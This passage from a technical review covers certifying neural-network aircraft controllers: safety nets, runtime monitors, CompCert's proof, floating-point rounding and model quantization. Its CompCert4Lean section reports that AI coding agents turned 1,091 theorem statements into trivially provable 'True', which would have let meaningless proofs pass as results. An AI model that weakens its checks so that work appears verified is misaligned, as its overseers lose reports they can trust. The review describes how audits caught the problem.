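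Published figures for this design conflict. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) attribute lists of 162 kB and 39 kB to the same study, and networks of 122 MB and 218 MB. The network sizes are hard to believe, since 45 networks with six hidden layers of 50 units need only 2.4 MB. Pagetti, who worked on the design, puts the networks at 3 MB.

Later designs don't use the boxes. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) propose a "safety net" that stores only the grid points where the networks fail, much as Majumdar and colleagues stored exceptions for their synthesized controllers. Developers don't need a network verifier for this, but the guarantee covers only grid points, so the controller has to round each situation to the nearest grid point.

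Christensen and colleagues measured the memory needed for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. For comparison, the right column gives the size of a plain table with one byte per grid point, which is enough to store the best advisory.

| System | Grid points | Points where networks fail | Networks | Stored points | Total | Plain advisory table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
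| HCAS | 2.2 million | 0.35% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 2.1 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 2.23% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both safety nets are larger than plain advisory tables for the same grid points. Christensen and colleagues report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and more than one for VCAS, but they compare against the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table. That table covers far more situations and stores a score for every advisory, while these networks learned only which advisory is best. Much of the VCAS total comes from a wasteful storage format that uses about 280 bytes per point. With 17 bytes per point, they estimate that the total would be about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain VCAS table. For HCAS, the networks alone would still be larger than the plain table.

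The full-scale ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion situations for each subsystem, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Christensen and colleagues expect a production version to be considerably larger than their prototypes. A plain table would grow too, so results from the small systems don't show which approach would be better at full scale.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, argue that the networks are unnecessary. In their tests, five of the networks that Katz and colleagues had used gave the table's advisory in 92–99% of the situations that need no turn, but in only 57–70% of those that do. Julian and colleagues' best networks did much better on turns, so these five may not be representative. Boniol and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that adding a safety net would bring storage to at least 65 MB for each of the five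 possible previous advisories.

Their decision diagrams store the table's best advisory at every grid point exactly and need 1.8–2.8 MB for each previous advisory, or about 12 MB in total. On four small computers, evaluating a diagram took 3–7 microseconds on average, compared with 72–514 for a network. These results are a strong argument for the first view when there is only one intruder. But the diagrams don't contain the scores that ACAS Xu combines when there are several intruders. The HCAS and VCAS safety nets have the same weakness. Damour and colleagues' networks estimate scores, but their proofs cover only the best advisory in each situation, not the combined scores.

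Agreement with the table also guarantees safety only where the table is safe. Boniol and colleagues found that, in some situations where the previous advisory was a weak turn, the table violates property φ7, which forbids a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. A hybrid controller would reproduce these violations. Its supporters can reply that the table is part of an approved standard, so a developer can treat it as the requirement. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* builds a certification argument for ACAS Xu along these lines.

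### Sensing, fallback and switching

A monitor needs a safety condition that the machine can measure. Distance and speed are easy to measure, but a rule about pedestrians requires a component that recognizes them, usually another neural network. The monitor would then depend on the kind of component it is supposed to guard against.

One solution is to use a cruder condition. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover whose monitor ignores the camera and treats anything its laser scanner detects nearby as an obstacle. As the rover gets closer, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. When the team threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. A scanner fault that made an obstacle appear further away could still cause a collision. The team recommends a separate check for such faults but didn't build one. Zheng and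 colleagues suggest that perception software should report when it is uncertain, so that the rest of the system can respond.

The fallback also has to work from every state in which the monitor might activate it. The stopping formula ensures this by checking one cycle ahead. The pendulum's monitor checks only the current state, so a bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but left out the prediction because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated starting points along the edge of that region while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback never failed. This is reasonable evidence for a laboratory pendulum, but it doesn't prove that the fallback always works.

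The stopping monitor relies just as heavily on its value for b. On a slippery road where the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 25 metres to stop, and a monitor that assumes 5 m/s² would intervene far too late. Engineers can set b to 2 m/s², but the monitor then requires 27.02 metres in all weather. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying and may itself be a large program that needs verification.

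The learned controller is useful only while it is in control, so a more cautious monitor can reduce its benefit. If the monitor intervenes often, the fallback controls the machine most of the time, and the machine performs little better than it would without the network. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops.

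Engineers have several ways to reduce the interference. The gap between the pendulum's two thresholds, 0.1 and 1, prevents rapid switching, although it also keeps the fallback in control for longer. Limiting a command can be less disruptive than replacing it. In one test, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, but the rover still reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. A monitor can also check the proposed action instead of the worst possible one. In the stopping example, if the controller proposes only to hold the car's speed, the car needs 11.00 metres instead of 11.41.

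The monitor and the fallback need their own memory and processor time, even while the learned controller is in control. Their calculations may take only microseconds, but Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the hypervisor makes the hardware and software more complex and requires specialist knowledge. Engineers still have to test whether the learned controller performs its task, because the monitor checks only safety.

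## What a certified compiler proves about a controller's code

Under all four views, a compiler has to translate source code, whether for a table lookup, a network or a monitor. The views differ on how useful a certified compiler's proof is when nobody wrote the controller's logic, because a correct compiler will also translate a bad network faithfully.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert, the best-known certified compiler, translates almost all of the C language into code for PowerPC, ARM, RISC-V and x86 processors. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof mechanically.

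The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour. Leroy (2020), in *The CompCert C verified compiler*, defines this as whether the program ends normally, ends in an error or runs forever, together with the sequence of its inputs and outputs. These include reads and writes of variables marked "volatile", which a controller can use to exchange data with sensors and actuators. If S is the source program and A the assembly code, the theorem is

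compile(S) = OK(A) and S cannot go wrong ⟹ Behaviours(A) ⊆ Behaviours(S).

If compilation succeeds and the source program can never perform an undefined operation, such as integer division by zero, then the assembly code can do only what the source program allows.

The first condition is needed because CompCert may reject a program, for example one with a function that needs more than 4 GB of local variables. The symbol ⊆ is needed because C sometimes allows several behaviours. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, give the example of a program that computes f() + g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". C doesn't fix which function runs first, so the output may be "fg" or "gf". CompCert always calls g first, so the compiled program can only print "gf".

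The theorem lets engineers apply what they prove about the source code to the assembly code without repeating the proof. For example, if an analysis tool proves that the source code never commands a turn faster than 3 degrees per second, then the assembly code never does either.

CompCert compiles a program in passes that each make one change, such as removing redundant calculations or assigning variables to registers. For each pass, the developers defined when a state of the new program matches a state of the old one. They then proved that if the two programs start in matching states, they go on to reach matching states, with the same inputs and outputs along the way. Chaining these proofs together gives the theorem for the whole compiler. By 2016 the proof had reached 100,000 lines and taken six person-years.

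There is also experimental evidence from a random-testing campaign that found more than 325 bugs in other compilers. The testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and Leroy quotes them as saying that, in early 2011, it was the only compiler in which they could not find wrong-code errors.

### What lies outside the theorem

The proof covers the largest and most intricate part of the compiler, but a good deal lies outside it.

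| Outside the theorem | What could go wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined behaviour in the source | The compiled program may do anything | A static analyser proves that there is none |
| Preprocessing, type checking and some simplification of the C text | CompCert may translate a different program from the one in the file | Test suites, and comparison of the simplified program with the original |
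| Assembling and linking | The executable may contain wrong instructions or addresses | A tool compares the executable with CompCert's assembly code |
| The mathematical models of C and the processor | A model may differ from the language standard or the chip | Tests of the models |
| Code that CompCert did not compile | A library may contain errors or break the program's assumptions | Separate verification |
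| Running time and memory use | The program may miss a deadline or run out of stack | Analysis of the executable |
| Hardware | The processor may not execute the instructions correctly | Hardware tests and redundant computers |

Some of these gaps have narrowed. CompCert's parser, which works out the grammatical structure of the C text, now has its own proof. AbsInt sells a tool called Valex that checks assembling and linking by disassembling the finished executable and comparing each function with CompCert's assembly code. In 2018 it supported only PowerPC.

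Undefined behaviour is a bigger concern for tables than for networks. In a network's code, every array index comes from a loop with constant limits, so an analyser can easily show that it stays within the array. A table lookup computes its index from sensor readings. If a faulty sensor reports a distance beyond the last grid point and the code doesn't check for this, the program reads past the end of the table, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what happens next. Leroy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that writes just past the end of a two-element array. The write may hit unused memory and do no harm, or it may overwrite the function's return address, so that the program continues at an arbitrary place. CompCert may also delete the write because the array is unused.

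The theorem does not cover time or memory. An executable could miss every deadline without contradicting it, so engineers still need to bound the worst-case execution time and the stack. CompCert helps them indirectly through annotations. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, gives the example of a table lookup. Their timing analyser could not work out the range of an index computed from a floating-point number, so it had to assume that the program might read from anywhere in memory. The programmer can add an annotation next to the lookup stating that the index lies between 0 and 9. CompCert treats the annotation as observable behaviour, like a print statement, but generates no instructions for it. The proof then guarantees that the annotation appears at the right point in the assembly code and names the register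 that holds the index. The programmer still has to make sure that the range is right.

CompCert's proof may not cover fast network code. According to the CompCert website, the guarantee applies only to programs that CompCert has compiled as a whole. ACETONE's fast matrix routine is partly in assembly language, so the proof would not cover that routine, which accounts for most of the network's running time.

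Without such a routine, the network will run more slowly. On PowerPC and ARM, CompCert's code is about 10–20% slower than the code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, with optimization on. The gap is larger for matrix calculations because CompCert does not optimize loops aggressively. A small controller such as an ACAS Xu network may still run fast enough, but an image network is much less likely to.

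### A dot product with three terms

A network mostly computes sums of products, so how the compiler handles rounding affects nearly every number the network produces. In *Verified compilation of floating-point computations*, Boldo, Jourdan and colleagues (2015) extended CompCert's proof to floating-point arithmetic. They defined the operations exactly in Coq, based on the IEEE 754 standard that most processors follow, and proved that compilation preserves that definition. CompCert was the first compiler with such a proof.

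Consider the expression

w1\*x1 + w2\*x2 + w3\*x3.

C lets the compiler compute the products in any order, since the order does not affect the result. The grouping of the additions can change the result, and C fixes it from left to right. The program multiplies and rounds three times, adds the first two products and rounds, then adds the third and rounds again. CompCert's output must give the same result as these five rounded operations. It also uses the precision of the variables' type, without extra digits, which rules out the discrepancy in Leroy's earlier example of x + 1.0.

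Other compilers may depart from this by regrouping the additions, usually when the user has chosen a "fast-math" setting, or by using a fused multiply-add, a processor instruction that multiplies and adds but rounds only once. To see the effect, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, the weights are 1.01, −1.02 and 0.004, and the inputs are 1.01, 1 and 1. The first product is exactly 1.0201, which rounds to 1.02.

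| Treatment | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, rounding every operation | 1.02 − 1.02 = 0, then 0 + 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Third product added before the second | 1.02 + 0.004 rounds to 1.02, then 1.02 − 1.02 | 0 |
| First multiplication fused with the first addition | 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001, then 0.0001 + 0.004 | 0.0041 |

The exact answer is 0.0041, so the fused version is the most accurate here. CompCert's result is less accurate, but an engineer can predict it from the source code.

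Fusing is hard to predict because a compiler can often do it in more than one way. The newsgroup post *Compiler optimization and floating point operations* (2013) points out that a compiler can fuse either of the two multiplications in a\*b + c\*d, and the results may differ. In the example above, fusing the second multiplication instead of the first gives 0.004 again. The choice may also depend on the surrounding code. *-ffp-contract=fast* (2021) explains that GCC fuses operations by default on 64-bit x86 processors, and that other optimizations, such as copying a function's body into the place that calls it, create new opportunities to fuse. A developer who changes only the optimization settings may therefore change the network's output. Intel's compiler has the same default and can fuse operations even across separate statements, though users can switch this off (Intel, 2026).

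CompCert's strictness about the order of floating-point operations can make code slower. Becker, Rabe and colleagues note in *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML* that neither CompCert nor CakeML offered the fast-math optimizations of mainstream compilers. Those optimizations can make long sums much faster by regrouping them so that a processor can add several parts at once. A developer who wants that speed from CompCert has to regroup the sum in the source code, and the compiler then preserves the new order.

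### Networks and rule sets as source code

One reason to doubt the value of certified compilers for networks is that the code is easy to test. A feed-forward network runs the same short loops in every cycle, so if the compiler got an array index wrong, almost every output would change, and a few test inputs would probably reveal it. The remaining risk is mostly in the weights, which a compiler proof doesn't address.

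This argument is fairly strong for small networks in plain C, but it doesn't work for rules written as code. Each run of the dtControl tree with over 900,000 nodes follows only one path, so a compiler bug that affected a single branch could go undetected through millions of tests. A certified compiler's proof covers every branch, so it is more useful for a very large rule set than for a network. If the rules are in a data file, the code is only a short interpreter, and testing is again quite effective.

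For a network, the proof has other uses. It guards against compiler errors that appear only for unusual values, such as the "not a number" result of an invalid operation, which ordinary tests may never produce. It also ensures that results engineers have obtained about the C code hold for the compiled code, down to the last digit. Finally, it allows developers of highly critical software to switch on optimizations they would otherwise avoid, although the main evidence for this comes from conventional controllers.

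### Flight control at Airbus

For the most critical software, aircraft makers have often compiled with optimization off. Bedin França and colleagues explain why Airbus did so. Its engineers draw flight control laws as diagrams, called sheets, in SCADE, a graphical language for controllers. Each sheet connects standard symbols, such as an addition or a filter, and a code generator turns it into C. Without optimization, the compiler translates each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers can verify those patterns thoroughly once, instead of examining every sheet after each compilation. Optimization might produce different instructions for the same symbol each time it appears.

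To measure the effect of this, the team used CompCert to compile about 3,600 sheets, which were equivalent to a complete flight control program and used a library of 145 symbols. The table compares the results with those of the unoptimized compiler Airbus was using.

| Part of the program | Change in WCET | Change in code size |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, on average | −10.6% | −13.8% |
| Sheets with a medium WCET | −12.6% | −14.3% |
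| The slowest tenth of sheets | −3.8% | −12.4% |
| The smallest tenth of sheets | −2.0% | −14.6% |

Most of the gain came from keeping intermediate results in registers instead of writing them to memory and reading them back. The slowest sheets gained little because they spend much of their time waiting for hardware. On a few sheets, CompCert did worse than the old compiler.

A reduction of 10.6% is useful in flight control, where computers stay in service for a long time. But it comes from comparing moderate optimization with none, and an ordinary optimizing compiler might have achieved a larger one. CompCert's advantage is that engineers may be able to justify using its optimizations. When the team published these results in 2012, it was still working out how to justify them under the aviation rules.

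### From proof to qualification

The engine maker MTU was the first to complete such a process, in the nuclear industry. Its diesel engines, which produce up to 7 MW, drive emergency generators that keep a nuclear plant's control and cooling systems running if the grid fails. In November 2017, MTU qualified CompCert for the engines' control software under the nuclear standard IEC 60880.

Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, describe how MTU checked each stage of the build separately. A test suite covered the preprocessor, and coding rules limited the source code to features that the suite had tested. MTU relied on CompCert's proof for compilation itself and used the analyser Astrée to exclude undefined behaviour. Valex checked the assembled and linked executable. MTU also ran a public test suite on the compiler and tested the finished software in a simulator and on an engine.

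The 28% fall in processor load reported earlier combines a 41% fall in the WCET of the main function with falls of 19–22% for the timer interrupt handlers. The bound on stack memory fell by about 40%.

MTU's success is weak evidence about floating-point networks, because its coding rules largely restrict programs to integers. But its approach could also apply to a network. The engineers used the proof where it was strongest and other methods elsewhere, without needing a proof of the entire chain.

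Aviation took longer. CompCert was first released publicly in March 2008, but no project obtained certification credit for using it under DO-178C until the beginning of 2026, when a new computer for the ATR 42 and 72, two regional propeller aircraft, did so. Credit means that developers may drop, reduce or automate some of the work that DO-178C would otherwise require. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* gives the example that formal verification of the source code can replace some tests of the executable. The CompCert project describes the qualification as a huge effort, for which Airbus provided guidance.

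### Lustre, SCADE and Vélus

A C program may still request memory while it runs or loop forever, and a correct compiler will preserve both faults. Engineers can avoid them by starting from a language that cannot express them. Lustre, the research language from which SCADE developed, treats every variable as a sequence with one value per cycle. A counter of alerts looks like this:

n = (0 fby n) + (if alert then 1 else 0)

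The operator "fby" means "followed by". The expression 0 fby n is 0 in the first cycle and, in every later cycle, the value n had one cycle earlier. If an alert occurs in the second and third cycles, n takes the values 0, 1, 2.

The compiler reserves one memory location for each fby and translates the equations into a function that runs once per cycle. The core language has no recursion, no unbounded loops and no way to request memory. The compiler also rejects equations such as n = n + 1, in which a value depends on itself within the same cycle. Every accepted program therefore runs in fixed memory and finishes each cycle in a bounded number of steps, though engineers still need a WCET analysis to bound the execution time.

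A feed-forward network fits this model easily because it carries nothing over from one cycle to the next. The ACAS Xu controller around it must store the previous advisory, which takes one fby. A recurrent network, such as the speech network described earlier, would need one fby for each number it carries forward.

Vélus, a research compiler developed at Inria in France, extends the proof up to this level. It translates Lustre into one of CompCert's intermediate languages, and CompCert compiles that to assembly code. Vélus's theorem, also proved in Coq, is that if the Lustre equations define a sequence of outputs for a given sequence of inputs, the assembly code runs forever, reads those inputs and writes exactly those outputs. The first version, from 2017, handled single numbers but not arrays, so a network layer with 2,500 weights would have needed 2,500 separate products in its equations.

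Industry mostly relies on qualified generators instead. Airbus qualified its generator for SCADE sheets as a development tool for level A software, so its engineers have less source code to verify by hand. Qualification rests on requirements, reviews and tests of the generator, and tests can cover only some of the diagrams that engineers might draw. The proof of Vélus covers every program it accepts, but an aircraft project can't use that proof to skip work until a regulator agrees. CompCert reached that point almost 18 years after its first release. A proved generator for networks would have to go through the same process, although it could now follow CompCert's example.

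### CompCert4Lean and the cost of a proof

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was reason enough not to attempt such a generator. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that one expert directed many AI coding agents, which rewrote the core of CompCert, including its proofs, in the theorem prover Lean and proved all 4,908 recorded obligations in about six weeks. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, and the current one has taken several dozen.

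The expert sent 1,071 messages, of which 951 were about organizing the work and only three gave technical direction. The agents processed at least 83.5 billion tokens (the units of text that language models read and write). The new compiler produces code only for x86-64 processors, so it can't yet replace CompCert on the PowerPC and ARM chips common in embedded systems.

The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and left most of the proofs for later. Every file compiled, but the first audit found that 1,091 statements had become simply "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately, so the project could have reported more than a thousand proved theorems that meant nothing.

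Trying to prove a statement tends to reveal when it is too strong. In one case, the translation of a theorem about floating-point numbers had dropped two of its conditions, which made it false. The agents found a counterexample while trying to prove it and restored the conditions. A statement that is too weak can still be proved, so someone has to compare it with its intended meaning. Reviewing and repairing the definitions and statements took about 59% of the tokens.

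The agents could make that comparison because they had the original CompCert. No machine-checked proof shows that the two versions are equivalent, but there is good evidence that they are. With optimization on, both compilers produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages for all 18,807 programs compared.

Rewriting an existing proof is easier than inventing one, so the six weeks may be a poor guide to how long a new compiler would take. In a second, more informative experiment, the team gave an agent running GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the Lean compiler's output faster while keeping the theorem intact. The agent designed and proved three new optimizations without further human input. One unrolls loops, copying a loop's body so that the program needs fewer jumps. Another reorders neighbouring instructions, but only when neither uses the other's result, so the additions in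 a sum keep their order. With these optimizations and other changes, 29 test programs ran in 11.7% less time than when compiled with the original CompCert, but compilation took about twice as long.

These results suggest that a proved compiler for small networks is now practical. A generator for feed-forward ReLU networks needs only a few templates, and each proof would have to show that a loop with fixed limits sums the right products in the stated order. CompCert could handle the translation from C to assembly. More complex generators would need harder proofs, especially if they divide the work among several cores or use vector registers.

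Researchers have proved correct a compiler for ATL, a small language for calculations on arrays. ATL lets programmers rearrange a calculation for speed, and its compiler turns the result into ordinary loops. The Coq proof exposed an error in the compilation method that the developers had published earlier. To use ATL for a controller, someone would still have to connect it to a trained network at one end and a certified C compiler at the other.

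As proofs take less work to produce, a larger share of the work is writing the theorem. CompCert's developers could start from the C standard, and the CompCert4Lean agents could start from CompCert. The developers of a neural-network compiler would need an equally precise definition of what each layer computes, including how it rounds. People would have to check that definition because there is no earlier proof to compare it with.

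## Whether the deployed code still computes the trained model

CompCert's proof covers only the steps from C code onward. A learned controller is first trained in a Python framework such as Keras or PyTorch, and several tools then transform the network before any C code exists. The common tools have no comparable proof.

### From the training framework to C

| Step | What the tool does | What can change |
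|---|---|---|
| Export | Translates the network into a file format such as ONNX, which describes it as a graph of operators and their parameters | An operator may have no exact equivalent in the new format |
| Graph rewriting | Merges, reorders or removes operators to save time | A rewrite may be valid for exact numbers but not for rounded ones |
| Quantization (optional) | Stores numbers with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers | Nearly every intermediate result shifts slightly |
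| Code generation | Turns each operator into loops and approximates functions such as the exponential | The order of additions and the approximations may differ from the framework's |

Export can go wrong because frameworks and file formats have different operators. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) give the example of a PyTorch function that finds the largest value in each row and becomes two operators in ONNX. Some exporters also trace the network by running it once and recording the operators it uses. *TorchProbe* (Su, Geng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trace loses the program's control flow. If the original treats positive and negative inputs differently, the exported file contains only the path taken in the recorded run. A plain feed-forward network has no such branches, but more complex models may.

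A compiler's rewrite can be correct in ordinary mathematics and still change a program's output. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) gives an example with softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The test program summed those numbers and rounded the total down to a whole number. PyTorch's compiler replaced the sum with exactly 1. But rounding error can make the computed sum 0.9999999, in which case the original program outputs 0 and the compiled one outputs 1.

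Quantization changes the numbers deliberately. The simplest form picks a scale s and replaces each number x with the integer nearest to x/s. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.834 becomes 83, which stands for 0.83. A signed 8-bit integer can't exceed 127, so this scale can't represent anything above 1.27. A larger scale covers a wider range but makes the rounding coarser. To choose scales for the intermediate results, the quantization tool usually runs the network on a few hundred sample inputs, a step called calibration.

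Many failures have more ordinary causes. *TorchLean* lists arrays of the wrong shape, different conventions for padding image edges, and mismatches in how programs prepare the input data.

### The model description in ED-324

The draft aviation standard ED-324 deals with this gap by splitting development into two phases. Developers first train the network and verify it in the training framework, then implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify the implementation. The machine learning model description comes between the two phases and specifies every operator, the connections between operators and the trained parameters. It leaves out anything that matters only for training, such as the loss function.

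Valot and colleagues call the network in the training software the training framework model and the network on the aircraft the target model. They derive two objectives from the draft. The description must unambiguously define each operator and how the operators combine, and the target model must preserve the meaning of the description. If it does, developers don't have to repeat the first phase's accuracy, stability and robustness checks on the target.

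They also considered two more extreme approaches. Developers could repeat every check on the target and correct the implementation wherever one failed, or they could work out exactly how the training software performs each calculation and reproduce it to the last bit. Exact replication takes a great deal of work, and the result applies to only one version of the training software, which changes regularly. An earlier team tried it with ACAS Xu and, according to Valot and colleagues, found it laborious because so many components affect the result.

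### Four levels of replication

A description can be more or less detailed. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0: mathematics | The formula for each operator, using exact numbers |
| SL1: number formats | The format of each number, such as 32-bit floating point, and what happens when a result doesn't fit |
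| SL2: order of operations | The sequence of individual additions and multiplications, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3: execution on hardware | The rounding mode, and the registers and instructions that carry out each operation |

An SL1 description must specify what 127 + 1 gives for 8-bit integers, since one implementation may wrap around to −128 and another may stay at 127. It still allows the three-term dot product from the previous section to come to 0.004, 0 or 0.0041. SL2 fixes the order of the additions, which rules out 0, and SL3 also specifies whether to fuse a multiplication with an addition. At SL3, the target model's outputs match the training framework model's exactly.

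CompCert is useful near the top of this scale. If a developer writes an SL2 description as C code, CompCert preserves the order of the operations and the rounding of each one. But it can't show that the training software performed them in the same order.

### The error budget

Most projects don't need exact replication, because a small difference is harmless if the trained model has some accuracy to spare. Valot and colleagues turn this into a budget. Let f(x) be the true value for an input x, f₁(x) the trained model's output and f₂(x) the target's output. The designers set a limit R on the error and reserve part of it, e, for the implementation. They then need to establish two facts:

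- The trained model errs by at most R − e, so |f₁(x) − f(x)| ≤ R − e.
- The target differs from the trained model by at most e, so |f₂(x) − f₁(x)| ≤ e.

The target's error can't exceed the sum of these two differences:

|f₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₂(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f(x)| ≤ e + (R − e) = R.

If the limit is 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, the implementation may add an error of up to e = 0.45. If the model's largest error equals the limit, e is zero and the implementation must replicate the model exactly.

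The budget also divides the work. The people who train the model check it against the true values, using a slightly stricter limit. The implementers only compare two sets of outputs, so they don't need the true values or knowledge of how the designers measure accuracy.

Designers usually set limits on several measures of error, and each needs its own formula. For the average absolute error, the implementation again adds at most e. For the mean squared error, Valot and colleagues give an increase of at most e² + 2e·|bias|, where the bias is the average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling out. This formula can underestimate the increase. Suppose a model has errors of +1 and −1 on two samples, so its bias is zero. If the implementation changes them to +1.1 and −1.1, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula gives a maximum of 1.01. Replacing |bias| with the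 average absolute error gives a correct bound, which is exactly 1.21 in this example.

A controller that picks the action with the best score needs a different test. If each score can shift by up to e, the choice can change only where the best two scores are within 2e of each other. With scores of 0.50 and 0.47, a shift of 0.01 can't change the action, but a shift of 0.02 can. For classifiers, Valot and colleagues propose shifting the scores by various amounts, recording how far the accuracy could fall, and finding the largest shift the designers can accept. But limiting the loss of accuracy does not prevent individual decisions from changing.

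### Two helicopter models on a PowerPC processor

Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA tried the method on two networks trained in Keras in single precision. One estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 quantities measured at 16 points in time, using three layers of long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent unit. The other estimates the loads on an aircraft, using three ordinary layers with ReLU activations.

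They exported both networks to ONNX and always had to adjust the file, because the code generators support only some ONNX operators. They used two generators, ACETONE and onnx2c, for the loads model. No generator they considered supported LSTM, so they built the weight estimator by hand as a SCADE model and generated the C code with SCADE. They then compiled the code with optimization off and ran it on an NXP T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems.

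The designers' tightest requirement for the weight estimator was an R² of at least 0.83. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a model accounts for, and is unrelated to the limit R above. The trained model reached 0.841, which left a margin of 0.008 for differences in the output. The tightest margin for the loads model was 0.015. The table shows the largest difference from the trained model on any test sample and Valot and colleagues' verdict.

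| Version | Weight estimator (margin 0.008) | Loads model (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision, C code on PowerPC | 0.0000007, passes | 0.0000007, passes |
| Single precision, Intel server | 0.0000007, passes | 0.0000003, passes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, passes | 0.002, passes |
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits) | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004, passes | 0.002, passes |
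| 14-bit integers | 0.002, passes | 0.01, fails |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

Two verdicts for the loads model don't match the printed numbers. The table marks the bfloat16 and 14-bit versions as failing, although each has a largest difference of 0.01, below the margin of 0.015. Rounding doesn't seem to explain the mismatch, because Valot and colleagues give the differences to one significant digit, and a value above 0.015 would normally round to 0.02.

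The margins are also too wide, because the R² formula uses the bias in the same way as the mean squared error formula. With the average absolute error instead, the published figures give a margin of about 0.003 for both models. The two disputed versions would then clearly fail, and the 16-bit floating-point version of the weight estimator would be at the limit. The single-precision C code would still pass easily, since it differs from the trained model by less than 1/4000 of the corrected margin.

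This is good evidence that ordinary single-precision code can reproduce a small network closely enough on an aircraft-type processor, even with a hand-built model in between. The evidence for smaller number formats is weaker because those versions ran only on the Intel server, in a modified version of ONNX Runtime (software that executes ONNX files). The team didn't test quantized C code on the PowerPC.

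### Test samples and unseen inputs

The budget works for all inputs only if the difference stays within e for all of them. Valot and colleagues checked 4,288 samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the loads model. They acknowledge that this is not a proof and suggest that future work could prove the bound, or at least limit the probability of exceeding it.

Random sampling can miss rare disagreements between two versions of a model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL* that if the versions disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random samples will reveal no disagreement with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. By the same reasoning, 4,288 samples without a failure show with 95% confidence that failures affect less than about 0.07% of inputs. A controller that runs 50 times a second could still fail about every half minute. This bound holds only if the samples are independent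 and represent real operation, but neighbouring samples from one flight tend to be alike.

If the largest difference in thousands of samples is a tiny fraction of the margin, ordinary rounding is unlikely to cause a difference that exceeds the margin elsewhere. A failure would probably need a different cause, such as a number too large for its format or an error in code that the samples never reached. This argument doesn't apply to a quantized version whose differences are already close to the margin.

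The tool *ProCerDCL* makes the sampling argument precise. It feeds random variations of one input to the original and compiled models and compares their decisions. It accepts the compiled model if the comparisons show with enough confidence that the two disagree on at most one variation in 1,000, and rejects it if they show with enough confidence that the disagreement rate exceeds that limit by a set margin. In 840 such checks, it accepted the compiled model in 817, rejected it in four and reached no conclusion in 19. The result applies only to the variations the user chose to sample, not to other situations the controller may meet.

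### How quantization changes decisions

Converting a model can change many of its decisions with little effect on its average accuracy. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used tools, then compared each decision with the original model's. All 34 strictly single-precision conversions matched the original model's decisions on every input (7,854 images or 1,938 sentences).

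The results for 8-bit integers were much worse. For two of the image classifiers, every 8-bit version lost between 3 and 84 percentage points of accuracy. Four versions of the other two kept their accuracy within one point of the original but changed 2.4–4.1% of decisions. In one of these, 102 wrong answers became right and 114 right answers became wrong, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points.

Calibration accounted for much of the variation. When Rane recalibrated that version with 256 different images, the two builds differed on 3.4% of decisions. Developers therefore need to freeze the scales along with the weights. Default settings can also matter. One tool's standard "single-precision" build used a less precise format internally and changed nine of one classifier's decisions.

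Where accuracy held up, most changes affected inputs on which the original model's top two choices were nearly tied, which suggests a quick test using only such inputs. Before converting anything, Rane selected the 200 most nearly tied images from a separate set of 2,000. Every image-classifier version that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the main test also changed at least one decision on these 200 images, and no exact conversion changed any. A team converting an ACAS Xu network could likewise concentrate on situations where two advisories have almost equal scores. A single change there may do little harm because the scores are so close, but repeated changes could make the aircraft reverse its turn.

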